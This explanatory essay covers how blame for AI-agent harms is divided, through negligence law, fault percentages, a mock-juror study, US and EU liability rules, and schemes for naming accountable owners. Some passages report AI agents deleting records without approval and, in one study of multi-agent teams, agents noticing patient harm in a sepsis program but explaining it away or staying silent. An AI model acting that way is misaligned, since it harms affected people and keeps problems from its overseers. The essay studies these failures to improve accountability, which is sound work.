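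Even with a complete log and an agreed model, someone has to choose the weights in the responsibility tensor, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose the manager is assigned 0.8 and the reviewer 0.2 for how the company designed its safeguards, and the reverse for how people did their jobs that day. If safeguards have a weight of 0.75 and daily practice 0.25, the manager's total is 0.65 and the reviewer's is 0.35. If the weights are swapped, the reviewer's total is 0.65.

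Hu and colleagues leave the weights to "domain-specific governance" and say that how to set and update them is an open research question. They want the parties to document the weights before a system goes into service, which is sensible because nobody yet knows who will need to avoid blame. In the billing case, though, the developer and the billing company would probably set the weights. They could agree to favour design over daily practice, or the reverse, without asking the customer who might lose money or the reviewer who might lose a job.

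A regulator or an industry standards body would be a better choice to set the weights, if it consulted workers and customers as well as companies. It could choose defaults for a type of work, such as handling customer records, and make companies justify any departure from them. Courts could still decide fault for themselves, as they already do without a formula.

Hu and colleagues expect people to disagree about the weights and regard this as an advantage, because writing a weight down lets people see the value judgment behind it and challenge it. This only works if the people affected by the weights can see them. If the weights are in a confidential contract between two companies, the reviewer may first learn of them after the records are gone.

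## How does the law divide fault, and who bears the AI's share?

American juries often divide fault into percentages, and they have no formula for doing so. In a negligence case, they may assign a share to each defendant and, if the victim was also careless, to the victim. Other rules, which vary by state, then turn those shares into payments, so the same percentages can leave a victim with most of the money, a third of it or nothing.

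### When is someone legally at fault?

People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes a reasonably foreseeable kind of harm. To decide what care is reasonable, courts often use a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, which Htin applies to AI. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

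> B < P × L

Suppose the billing company could have made its software ask for a second confirmation before deleting records, for $500 a year. If there was a 2% chance each year of a $100,000 loss without it, the expected loss was $2,000 a year, so leaving it out was negligent.

Htin points out that the formula works badly for people who have to check an AI system's output. If a diagnostic tool finds tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, the burden of verifying its results is practically infinite, so under the formula a doctor who doesn't verify them isn't negligent. Courts may then assume from the accident itself that somebody was careless.

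The billing company's reviewer is in a similar position. If each command took 20 minutes to check properly, checking 200 would take nearly 67 hours. The $500 confirmation is a much more realistic precaution, and only the company could have added it. Htin draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

### From percentages to payments

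Imagine that a jury finds the customer 10% at fault for keeping no backup, the billing company 60% and the developer 30%. Four rules determine what happens to the $100,000:

- Under comparative fault, the court deducts the customer's share, so the customer can recover $90,000.
- Under contributory negligence, an older rule that some states keep, a customer with any fault at all recovers nothing.
- Under several liability, each defendant pays only for its own share.
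- Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant.

| Rules | If both companies can pay | If the billing company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault with several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

Many states compromise by setting a threshold. In some, victims recover nothing if they bear half or more of the fault. In others, a defendant has to cover the other defendants' shares only if its own is at least 51%, so the developer here would again owe just $30,000.

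Employers are generally liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. The company therefore owes both the manager's share and the reviewer's, so the customer doesn't need to know which of them was more to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a Pennsylvania case in which a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two together, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

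So the division of fault may make no difference to the customer even when it matters a great deal to the reviewer. The reviewer is more likely to be penalized for their share in a disciplinary hearing than in court.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm its defective product does, even if the manufacturer was careful. Roger Traynor, a California judge, argued for this in 1944 in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across all its customers, which an injured person can't do.

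Under these last two doctrines, different parties bear an AI agent's share of the fault. If a court treats the agent like an employee, its share goes to the billing company, which put it to work. If a court treats it like a defective product, its share goes to the developer.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability for AI. Strict liability could make developers pay for every misuse of their models, which would be especially hard on open-source projects, and it suits products that don't change after people buy them. Htin would instead have courts presume that a developer was negligent when its system does unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. Victims then wouldn't have to explain how a neural network works internally. But a developer could follow the standard and still release an agent that deletes things, and the victim would then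 have to sue somebody else.

### What jurors do with the AI's share

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it doesn't appear on a real verdict form, and we can't tell from verdicts whether jurors blamed the AI or who ended up with its share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026) reports a mock-juror experiment meant to find out.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simple version of the legal test for fault. Each participant judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that built and deployed it. The table shows how often participants gave the AI itself some of the fault.

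| Story | What went wrong | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet, ignoring its warning to see a doctor, and fasted on a friend's advice. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers. | 39.6% |
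| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbouring shop's records from their shared server. | 37.1% |

In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned some of the payment rules and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed them what their answers meant in dollars.

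In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Some thought it had acted independently. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted important records without checking with anyone. Others blamed it even though they thought it could do only what the deployer allowed. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used in daily life were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

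That left 97 sets of answers in which the AI had a share to reassign. One participant wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden", but in 73% of these sets the deployer took over less than the AI's whole share, and some of it moved to the victim, the user or both. The researchers call this blame leakage.

They also used a stricter measure, because participants might simply have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, as American courts usually do when one defendant can't pay. In one California case, two defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the bill because the others were insolvent. By the stricter measure, blame leaked only if the victim or the user got more than a proportional increase and the deployer got less, which happened in 27% of the answers.

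### What the victim loses

Three participants first divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI and 15% to the AI itself. When they had to reassign the AI's 15%, one gave all of it to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and reduced the deployer's to 30%.

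The table shows what the author would recover under comparative fault. The last column applies if the editor has no money and the state uses several liability.

| What happens to the AI's 15% | Author / deployer / editor | Author recovers if both can pay | Author recovers if the editor can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbs it | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 11.8 / 47.1 / 41.2 | About $88,200 | About $47,100 |
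| The third participant's answer | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Although the facts are the same in every row, the author recovers $15,000 less under the third participant's answer than if the deployer absorbs the AI's share, and $25,000 less if the editor is broke.

It is harder to say how much of this happens because the AI can't be a defendant. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, and some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. The third participant reassigned the AI's 15% and also took ten points away from the deployer, which looks like a change of mind about the whole story.

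The 73% figure also depends on the assumption that the AI's share rightly belongs to the deployer. That is doubtful for the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, which supplied about 25 of the 97 answers, because the researchers deliberately made the deployer blameless in them. The 27% is better evidence of a problem, although it still comes from individuals answering an online survey, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors.

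### Should careless defendants pay for each other?

The researchers propose joint and several liability when two or more parties unintentionally cause a single harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. Under that rule, the author could collect the editor's share from the deployer if the editor couldn't pay. Based on the third participant's answer, the author would then recover $75,000 instead of $30,000.

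This rule might lead jurors to invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third phase tested this by giving some participants rules with a sharp threshold, such as the 51% rule, to see whether they would change their answers to cross it. They rarely did: 3.9% of answers crossed the threshold among those who learned such a rule, compared with 2.3% among those who didn't. The pooled results suggested that the rules made an outcome favourable to the victim about four percentage points more likely.

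The few who did cross usually gave a new reason unrelated to money. One participant raised a deployer's share from 10% to 51%, assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story included no such promise.

The proposal can't help when blame shifts to the victim, because the court deducts the victim's share before anyone pays. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame shifted only to the victim. The third participant's author would still be $15,000 worse off than if the deployer had taken on the AI's share.

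The main objection to joint and several liability is that it can be very unfair to a defendant who did little wrong. Somebody with 1% of the fault might have to pay nearly the whole loss because the others are bankrupt. The researchers acknowledge that the rule could slow innovation by small AI companies, but think stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm would be worth it. The rule would also apply to users, so if a small developer collapsed, a clinic that had used its system carelessly could have to pay the developer's share as well as its own.

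Judges could solve this more directly by telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's, just as they would count an employee's conduct as the employer's. This would protect victims from both kinds of leakage. The researchers give arguments for this rule but do not commit to it. It would work well in their stories, where one company had both built and deployed the AI. In the billing case, a court would still have to choose between the billing company and the developer. The researchers expect such companies to settle the matter by contract, which is likely to favour whichever has more bargaining power.

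### Colorado divides fault between companies

Colorado has legislated on this choice, but only for discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and insurance. If somebody sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must assign developers and deployers their relative shares of the fault.

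Suppose an applicant from a protected group wins $50,000 in a suit against the imaginary bank from the lending experiments and the vendor of its AI model, and the court finds the bank 70% at fault and the vendor 30%. The bank owes $35,000 and the vendor $15,000. The court divides fault between the companies, so the AI and the loan officer who followed its recommendation have no separate shares. The act doesn't create any new joint and several liability, so unless existing law provides for it, the applicant loses $15,000 if the vendor goes bankrupt.

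The vendor is liable only if the bank used the system in a way that the vendor had intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract generally can't make one company pay damages for the other's conduct, though the companies can still buy insurance. That restriction stops a powerful vendor from using the contract to make the bank pay for the vendor's share of the fault.

Consumers who get an unfavourable decision can also ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, the authority to overrule the decision and enough information to understand the system's output, and mustn't simply defer to it. These requirements resemble the questions about information, skill and authority in the earlier four-question test for fair blame. The definition doesn't mention time, so a company could comply with much of it and still give a reviewer 200 cases a day.

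The act replaces an earlier Colorado law on AI that never took full effect. The AI company xAI challenged that law in court, and a federal judge suspended its enforcement in April. According to the National Law Review, the new act makes many of xAI's claims moot because it drops the earlier law's duties on algorithmic discrimination. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules to implement the new act, and it must adopt final rules by 1 January.

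### California bars one excuse

California's law, AB 316, applies to a much wider range of harms but does less to divide the fault. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

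The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which the forbidden defence had succeeded. Its example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

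TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as banning all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that other defences and evidence remain available.

That change was reasonable, since a developer should be able to show that somebody else altered its system. It also means the law does little to prevent blame leakage. If the restaurant owner's AI had deleted the shop's records in California, the company behind it couldn't have argued that the AI acted on its own. But the company could have argued that the restaurant owner gave the AI poor instructions and that the shopkeeper should have kept a backup. Many mock jurors moved the AI's share of the blame to those same people.

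### Europe makes the manufacturer pay

The European Union has chosen strict liability. Its new product liability directive counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

Under the final text from the Council of the European Union, if a defective AI model causes harm as part of another company's product, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A third person's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, though the victim's own negligence can. So a manufacturer couldn't pay the victim less because a careless supervisor had approved a defective agent's action. Of the rules discussed here, this one gives manufacturers the least to gain in court from making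 a supervisor a moral crumple zone.

Htin adds that the directive makes claims easier to prove. If an AI system is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to show how it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did, and the developer has to rebut that presumption, perhaps with its logs.

Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning within their control. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That defence could bring back a version of the responsibility gap when an AI system misbehaves in an unforeseeable way, but individual countries may abolish the defence for particular types of product.

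The directive would not help the billing company's customer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. If an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but a business could not claim for lost customer records. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive also doesn't cover money that an agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client.

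The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament was divided in October over whether to bring them back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and a fine paid to a regulator doesn't compensate a customer. For now, businesses that lose money because of an AI agent have to rely on their contracts and each country's ordinary law.

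### Cars that drive themselves

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made the car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system.

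The jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. Autopilot had no share of its own, so any fault the jurors saw in it could only count against Tesla or McGee. They set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Tesla therefore faced about $243 million in damages, even though it had the smaller share of the fault. It said it would appeal.

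This result is more balanced than the one in the Tempe crash, where the operator was the only person charged with a crime. But the two cases aren't directly comparable, because civil juries can divide fault by percentage and criminal courts can't. A driver in McGee's position could owe compensation and also be prosecuted.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives. A company authorised by the government must answer to regulators for the driving instead. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car. The government aims to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

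An older British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue about their shares of the fault.

The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't, but the signal has to give them enough time. Autopilot wouldn't qualify for the immunity, because it requires the driver to watch the road throughout. The warning in Tempe wouldn't count as enough time, because it came a fifth of a second before the impact.

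## Does it help to name one responsible person in advance?

Courts and juries divide fault after a harm, but an organisation can decide beforehand who will answer for an AI agent's work. Similarly, Britain will authorise a company to answer for a self-driving car before it goes on the road. This way, customers and regulators know whom to question after a failure, and the named person has a strong reason to prevent one.

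### Why people leave problems to each other

People are less likely to deal with a problem when someone else could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and John Darley and Bibb Latané studied how it affects bystanders in emergencies in 1968. It makes a harm more likely, whereas the problem of many hands arises after the harm. In the billing case, the manager may have granted a broad permission because a reviewer would be checking the commands, and the reviewer may have assumed that nobody would let an agent do anything disastrous.

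Managers often hear that they should put one person in charge. It isn't obvious why this should ever work, because naming someone gives them no new powers and doesn't change the work. In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2025) use game theory to work out when the advice is right.

In the model, a manager promises each member of a team a bonus if the team reaches a target that takes work from more than one member. The manager learns whether the team reached the target but not who did what, and doesn't want to punish anyone who wasn't responsible for a failure.

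Li and Schnedler call someone "really responsible" for a failure if they caused it and others could have expected them to prevent it. In their example, Linda prepares a report for Robert to finish and submit that day, because she has an important client meeting. Robert leaves the office before the meeting starts. Linda could still finish and submit the report if she cancelled the meeting, but nobody would expect her to, so only Robert is really responsible.

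Now suppose the billing company wants three engineers, Priya, Tomas and Grace, to build a backup system. Each will get a $1,000 bonus if it works, and each has to put in effort that they value at $400. Any of them could get the project going by starting work and asking the other two to help. The manager would rather lose $2,500 than take a bonus away from an innocent engineer. If the manager makes all three responsible, nothing gets built:

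1. If nobody starts, at most one engineer is really responsible, namely the last one who had a chance to start. The others could each leave it to somebody after them.
2. The manager can't tell who that was, so each engineer has at most a one-in-three chance of being the culprit.
3. Withholding an engineer's bonus would save $1,000. But there is at least a two-in-three chance that the engineer is innocent, so it would also cost the manager at least two-thirds of $2,500, or about $1,667. The manager therefore pays all three.
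4. The engineers can work this out in advance. They will get their bonuses anyway, so none of them starts.

Li and Schnedler call this reputation free-riding. Each engineer is safe because the other two look just as suspicious. The manager's choice follows a simple rule:

> Withhold the bonus only if b > κ × (1 − p)

Here b is the bonus, κ is the manager's loss from punishing an innocent person, and p is the probability that the person in question is responsible.

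Suppose the manager instead names Priya and guarantees the other two bonuses even if the project fails. Tomas and Grace now have nothing to gain from starting, so the manager knows a failure must be Priya's. That makes p equal to 1, so the right-hand side falls to zero and the threat to withhold Priya's bonus becomes believable. Priya would rather do $400 worth of work than lose $1,000, so she starts and asks for help. The others agree because letting down a colleague who is already working would feel worse than doing the work.

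The guarantee is essential. If the manager could still withhold anyone's bonus, a failure might again be anybody's fault, and the manager would again pay everyone. (A manager who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can skip all this and threaten to withhold all three bonuses.)

The model also gives a reason to treat credit and blame differently. Everyone whose work was essential helped cause the success, so they share the credit, but only Priya takes the blame for a failure.

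Naming Priya works only if she can get the others to help. If none of the three could get the others to help, the project would fail no matter whom the manager named. If only one of them could, the manager would already know whom to blame and wouldn't need to name anyone.

The basic model also leaves out luck by assuming that the same work always produces the same result. Li and Schnedler say that naming one person can still work with some randomness, as long as results aren't too unpredictable and the manager accepts occasionally blaming someone who did nothing wrong. An AI agent that sometimes deletes records for no apparent reason would make both conditions harder to meet.

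The guarantee would be hard to accept in the billing case. If the company named the manager as responsible, it would have to protect even a reviewer who approved commands without reading them. A guarantee that covered honest mistakes but not deliberate neglect seems fairer, though Li and Schnedler's proof doesn't extend to it.

### Naming a safety lead among AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of assigning responsibility in teams made up entirely of AI agents. For two programming tasks, a project-manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that used the same model and did the whole task.

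Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and no program could fully meet both. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. In the other task, agents had to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views and contain little misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

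Teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for the two other models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company that has tested one agent on its own can't predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

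The agents in teams tended to keep to their own parts of the job. In an average of just 27% of the ordinary teams' runs, at least one agent noticed that the sepsis program was failing patients. Some agents that noticed explained the harm away, left it to another agent or said nothing. On the sepsis task, differences in whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better than the news result.

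The researchers also told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whatever its source. This is similar to making all three engineers responsible for the backup, and it didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers focused on safety, or telling agents to pass their concerns to the project manager.

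Two other changes raised the safety score more. In one, the project manager named a coding agent as safety lead, who could change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the score compared with an ordinary team, in percentage points across all five models. "Ns" again marks results that were not statistically significant.

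| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (ns) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (ns) |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. The safety lead alone made a large difference on the sepsis task but almost none on the news task, so naming one agent does not help in every case. Because the goals conflicted, safer programs generally cost more or attracted fewer views. An organisation that names a safety lead should decide beforehand how much it will give up on its other goals for safety.

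Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With the oldest model, Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals score better on ethics than a single agent's. With most of the other models, the ethics gap between teams and a single agent was smaller to begin with.

These agents had no bonuses to lose, so the fear of blame in Li and Schnedler's model probably doesn't explain why a safety lead helped. A simpler explanation is that checking the whole system became somebody's job. This should matter in mixed teams too, since people can also finish their own part without checking the whole. The results also suggest that supervisors can't count on agents to report problems outside their own tasks.

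The experiment doesn't show that a human safety lead would do as well as the AI lead. The AI lead could read the files and test the program about as fast as the other agents could write it, but a person responsible for eight agents might be as overstretched as the billing company's reviewer. People also have motives that the experiment didn't test, such as hiding a mistake from the colleague in charge. The researchers also used only Anthropic's models.

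### How British banks name people

Britain has been naming responsible people in its banks since 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that was lacking after the 2007–08 financial crisis. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime.

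Before someone can take a senior role, the bank must get the regulators' approval and send them a statement of responsibilities, which lists the areas that person will manage. It must send a new one whenever those responsibilities change significantly. The bank also keeps a map of how responsibilities are divided across the firm. According to Deloitte's *Senior Manager Regime* (2020), regulators expect the bank to assign each responsibility on the regulators' list to one senior manager. If two people share one, each is wholly responsible for it, which is how Kiener treats people who jointly contribute to a harm.

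A senior manager isn't automatically at fault when something goes wrong. Under the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the regulator has to prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for managing an activity involved in the breach
- the manager didn't take the steps that a competent person would have taken at that time and in that position.

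The FCA judges those "reasonable steps" by considering whether the manager understood the activity, dealt with known problems promptly and sought expert advice where appropriate. Managers can delegate, but only to someone with the necessary capacity, competence and skill, and must still oversee the work. The regulator can also check emails and minutes to find out who really ran the activity, so a bank can't settle the question with a misleading statement.

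If the billing company were a bank and the deletion broke a rule, the regulator could ask whether a senior manager had assessed the risk of the standing permission. That manager would also have trouble arguing that a reviewer who handled 200 approvals a day had the necessary capacity.

Other staff don't get the immunity that Li and Schnedler's model requires, because regulators can discipline many of them under separate conduct rules. The regime may work without that immunity because regulators can investigate who did what, whereas the manager in the model sees only the result.

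The evidence on whether this has improved behaviour is encouraging but weak. The PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime found that senior people were taking more responsibility and had become easier to hold to account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But only 120 of about 1,500 firms took part, as Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. They were also answering questions from their own regulator. The evaluation also found some unintended consequences, including a lack of diversity in recruitment, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*.

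Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* adds that in about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 notifications that senior managers had broken the conduct rules, although it had approved about 7,850 senior managers. This may be because nearly all of them behaved well or because firms rarely report their own bosses. The regime does at least show that large organisations can keep a record of who is responsible for what.

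### Who answers for an AI agent?

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance for organisations that use AI agents. In it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends giving every agent its own identity and tying that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent.

So the record needn't name a person. Naming a department could diffuse responsibility just as naming a whole team does, and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. Australia's government is stricter with its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires them to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. It suggests doing this even where agents make decisions autonomously over several steps.

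One of the Singapore framework's examples comes closer to naming a person. The accounting firm PwC uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and a "use case owner" is accountable for using the system responsibly and ensuring appropriate human oversight. Other employees check the drafts. This division seems sensible because the people who check the drafts aren't also responsible for making sure the checking is adequate.

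IMDA also recommends requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and blocking an action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If reviewers almost never object, or respond very quickly, they may be approving actions without thinking.

With those figures, the billing company might have noticed the problem before it lost any records. But they measure the reviewer's behaviour, so a careless company could use them to discipline the reviewer without shortening the queue. They would be more useful to a named owner who could shorten it.

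Dayos, a business software company that also appears in the framework, considered the workload before deploying its agent. For each type of IT request, it asked how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as changes to security or permissions.

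### A name without power

A company could misuse this practice by giving the title of "agent owner" to a junior employee and blaming that person for everything. That would formally create a moral crumple zone in advance. NHIMG, a security trade site, says that if the named person can't influence the agent's access or operating rules, the arrangement "is not real governance".

The objection holds for owners who have no power. Li and Schnedler's model suggests that naming such an owner would be useless as well as unfair, because someone who can't get others to cooperate can't prevent the failure. The remedy is to give the owner real power. A guarantor who promises that a research paper is sound needs access to the data, and someone who answers for an agent needs considerably more than that.

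The owner needs information about the whole system. The coding agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams often missed harm because they looked only at their own parts. The owner also needs time to understand that information, or reports about the queue will pile up unread.

A veto has to cover the agent's permissions as well as individual commands, or a standing permission could make the veto useless. The owner also needs a budget, because many of the best precautions cost money. An owner who sees that the company needs another reviewer but can't hire one will have to choose between stopping the agent and letting it run without enough review.

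Finally, the owner needs protection for refusing. A refusal delays work that other people want, and if the owner's boss treats every delay as a failure, the owner will soon stop using the veto. Protection could include the right to take a disagreement to someone outside the project and a rule against penalizing an owner for a refusal that was reasonable at the time.

The table shows what these powers would mean at the billing company, and how to tell if they exist only on paper.

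| Power | What the owner could do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See the agent's permissions, its commands and the length of the queue | The owner learns of problems from customers |
| Time | Investigate unusual commands and test the safeguards | Ownership is an extra duty on top of a full-time job |
| Veto | Withdraw the standing permission or stop the agent | Someone else can overrule the owner without giving a reason |
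| Budget | Hire a second reviewer or pay $500 a year for a second confirmation | Every precaution needs another department's money |
| Protection for refusing | Delay a repair until the agent's command is safe | The last owner who said no lost the job |

An owner with all these powers might refuse too often, since a deletion would harm them far more than a late repair. The company can reduce that risk by also holding the owner accountable for delays and crediting them when the agent works well. It should judge them by whether they took reasonable steps, as the British regulators do, so that they don't have to prevent every failure in order to keep their job.

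By this standard, the reviewer and the engineer who asked for the repair are both poor choices of owner, because neither controls the permission, the queue or the budget. The manager who granted the standing permission could withdraw it, but may not be able to hire anyone. So the company should either give that manager a budget or name somebody more senior who already has one.

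## Could a credit procedure be used to divide blame?

Naming an owner settles in advance who has to explain an agent's failure, but someone still has to decide afterwards whether the owner, the reviewer, the developer or somebody else was at fault. The billing company is a poor judge of this because it may be at fault itself. The Writers Guild already uses panels to settle disputes over who contributed what to a script, so perhaps a similar panel could divide blame.

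Imteyaz and colleagues come close to this idea when they ask what "forums" should judge work that people have done through agents. They planned to gather ideas at their workshop and did not propose a forum. The panel described here is a thought experiment based on the guild's rules, and so are most of the fixes suggested for cases where those rules don't work.

### Rules worth borrowing

According to WGA East, a screenwriter starting an assignment must ask the company for the names of any other writers on it and tell them about the assignment. Under a similar rule at the billing company, the reviewer would have known about the standing permission, and the manager would have known about the 200 approvals. Each might then have relied less on the other. After a failure, the company would have to notify everyone on the list, so it couldn't quietly blame the reviewer before anyone had questioned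 the manager.

The guild also presumes that a script handed in by two writers as a team is joint work unless one of them objected in writing at the time. WGA East wants writers to raise such doubts "openly and frankly at the time the work is done", not months later in a credit dispute. In a blame case, a dated message from the reviewer saying that nobody could check 200 commands a day would be strong evidence against whoever ignored it. But employees often keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, so a panel should count a warning in the reviewer's favour without counting silence against them.

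Contributor statements describe who did what after a research project is finished. For blame, it would be better to declare roles beforehand, when nobody knows what will go wrong. Hu and colleagues want each party to write a "responsibility envelope" before an agent goes into service, setting out that party's obligations and the limits of its power to intervene. A reviewer might write that a proper check takes 20 minutes, which allows 24 commands in an eight-hour day. Anyone who then sent the reviewer 200 commands a day would be breaking the company's plan.

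Guild arbiters don't know whose drafts they are reading. Hiding names could help in a blame case too, because a panel might go easy on an admired engineer or be hard on someone with a reputation for carelessness. The panel would still have to know each person's job, because rank affects whether an employee could have shortened the queue. Arbiters don't need that information to judge how much of a script each writer wrote.

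Where possible, the guild chooses arbiters with experience of the type of writing in dispute, and it excludes anyone with an interest in the outcome. Similarly, someone who has spent months approving agents' commands would know what a careful person can notice in two minutes and twenty-four seconds. But peers might be too forgiving, since the next case could be their own. A mixed panel would reduce this risk. For instance, an experienced reviewer could sit with an engineer who designs permissions and someone from a business that buys such services.

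Written reasons would be even more useful for blame than for credit. The panel should have to say what each person it faults ought to have done and how they could have done it. To fault the reviewer, for example, it would have to explain how the reviewer could have done a 20-minute check in under two and a half minutes.

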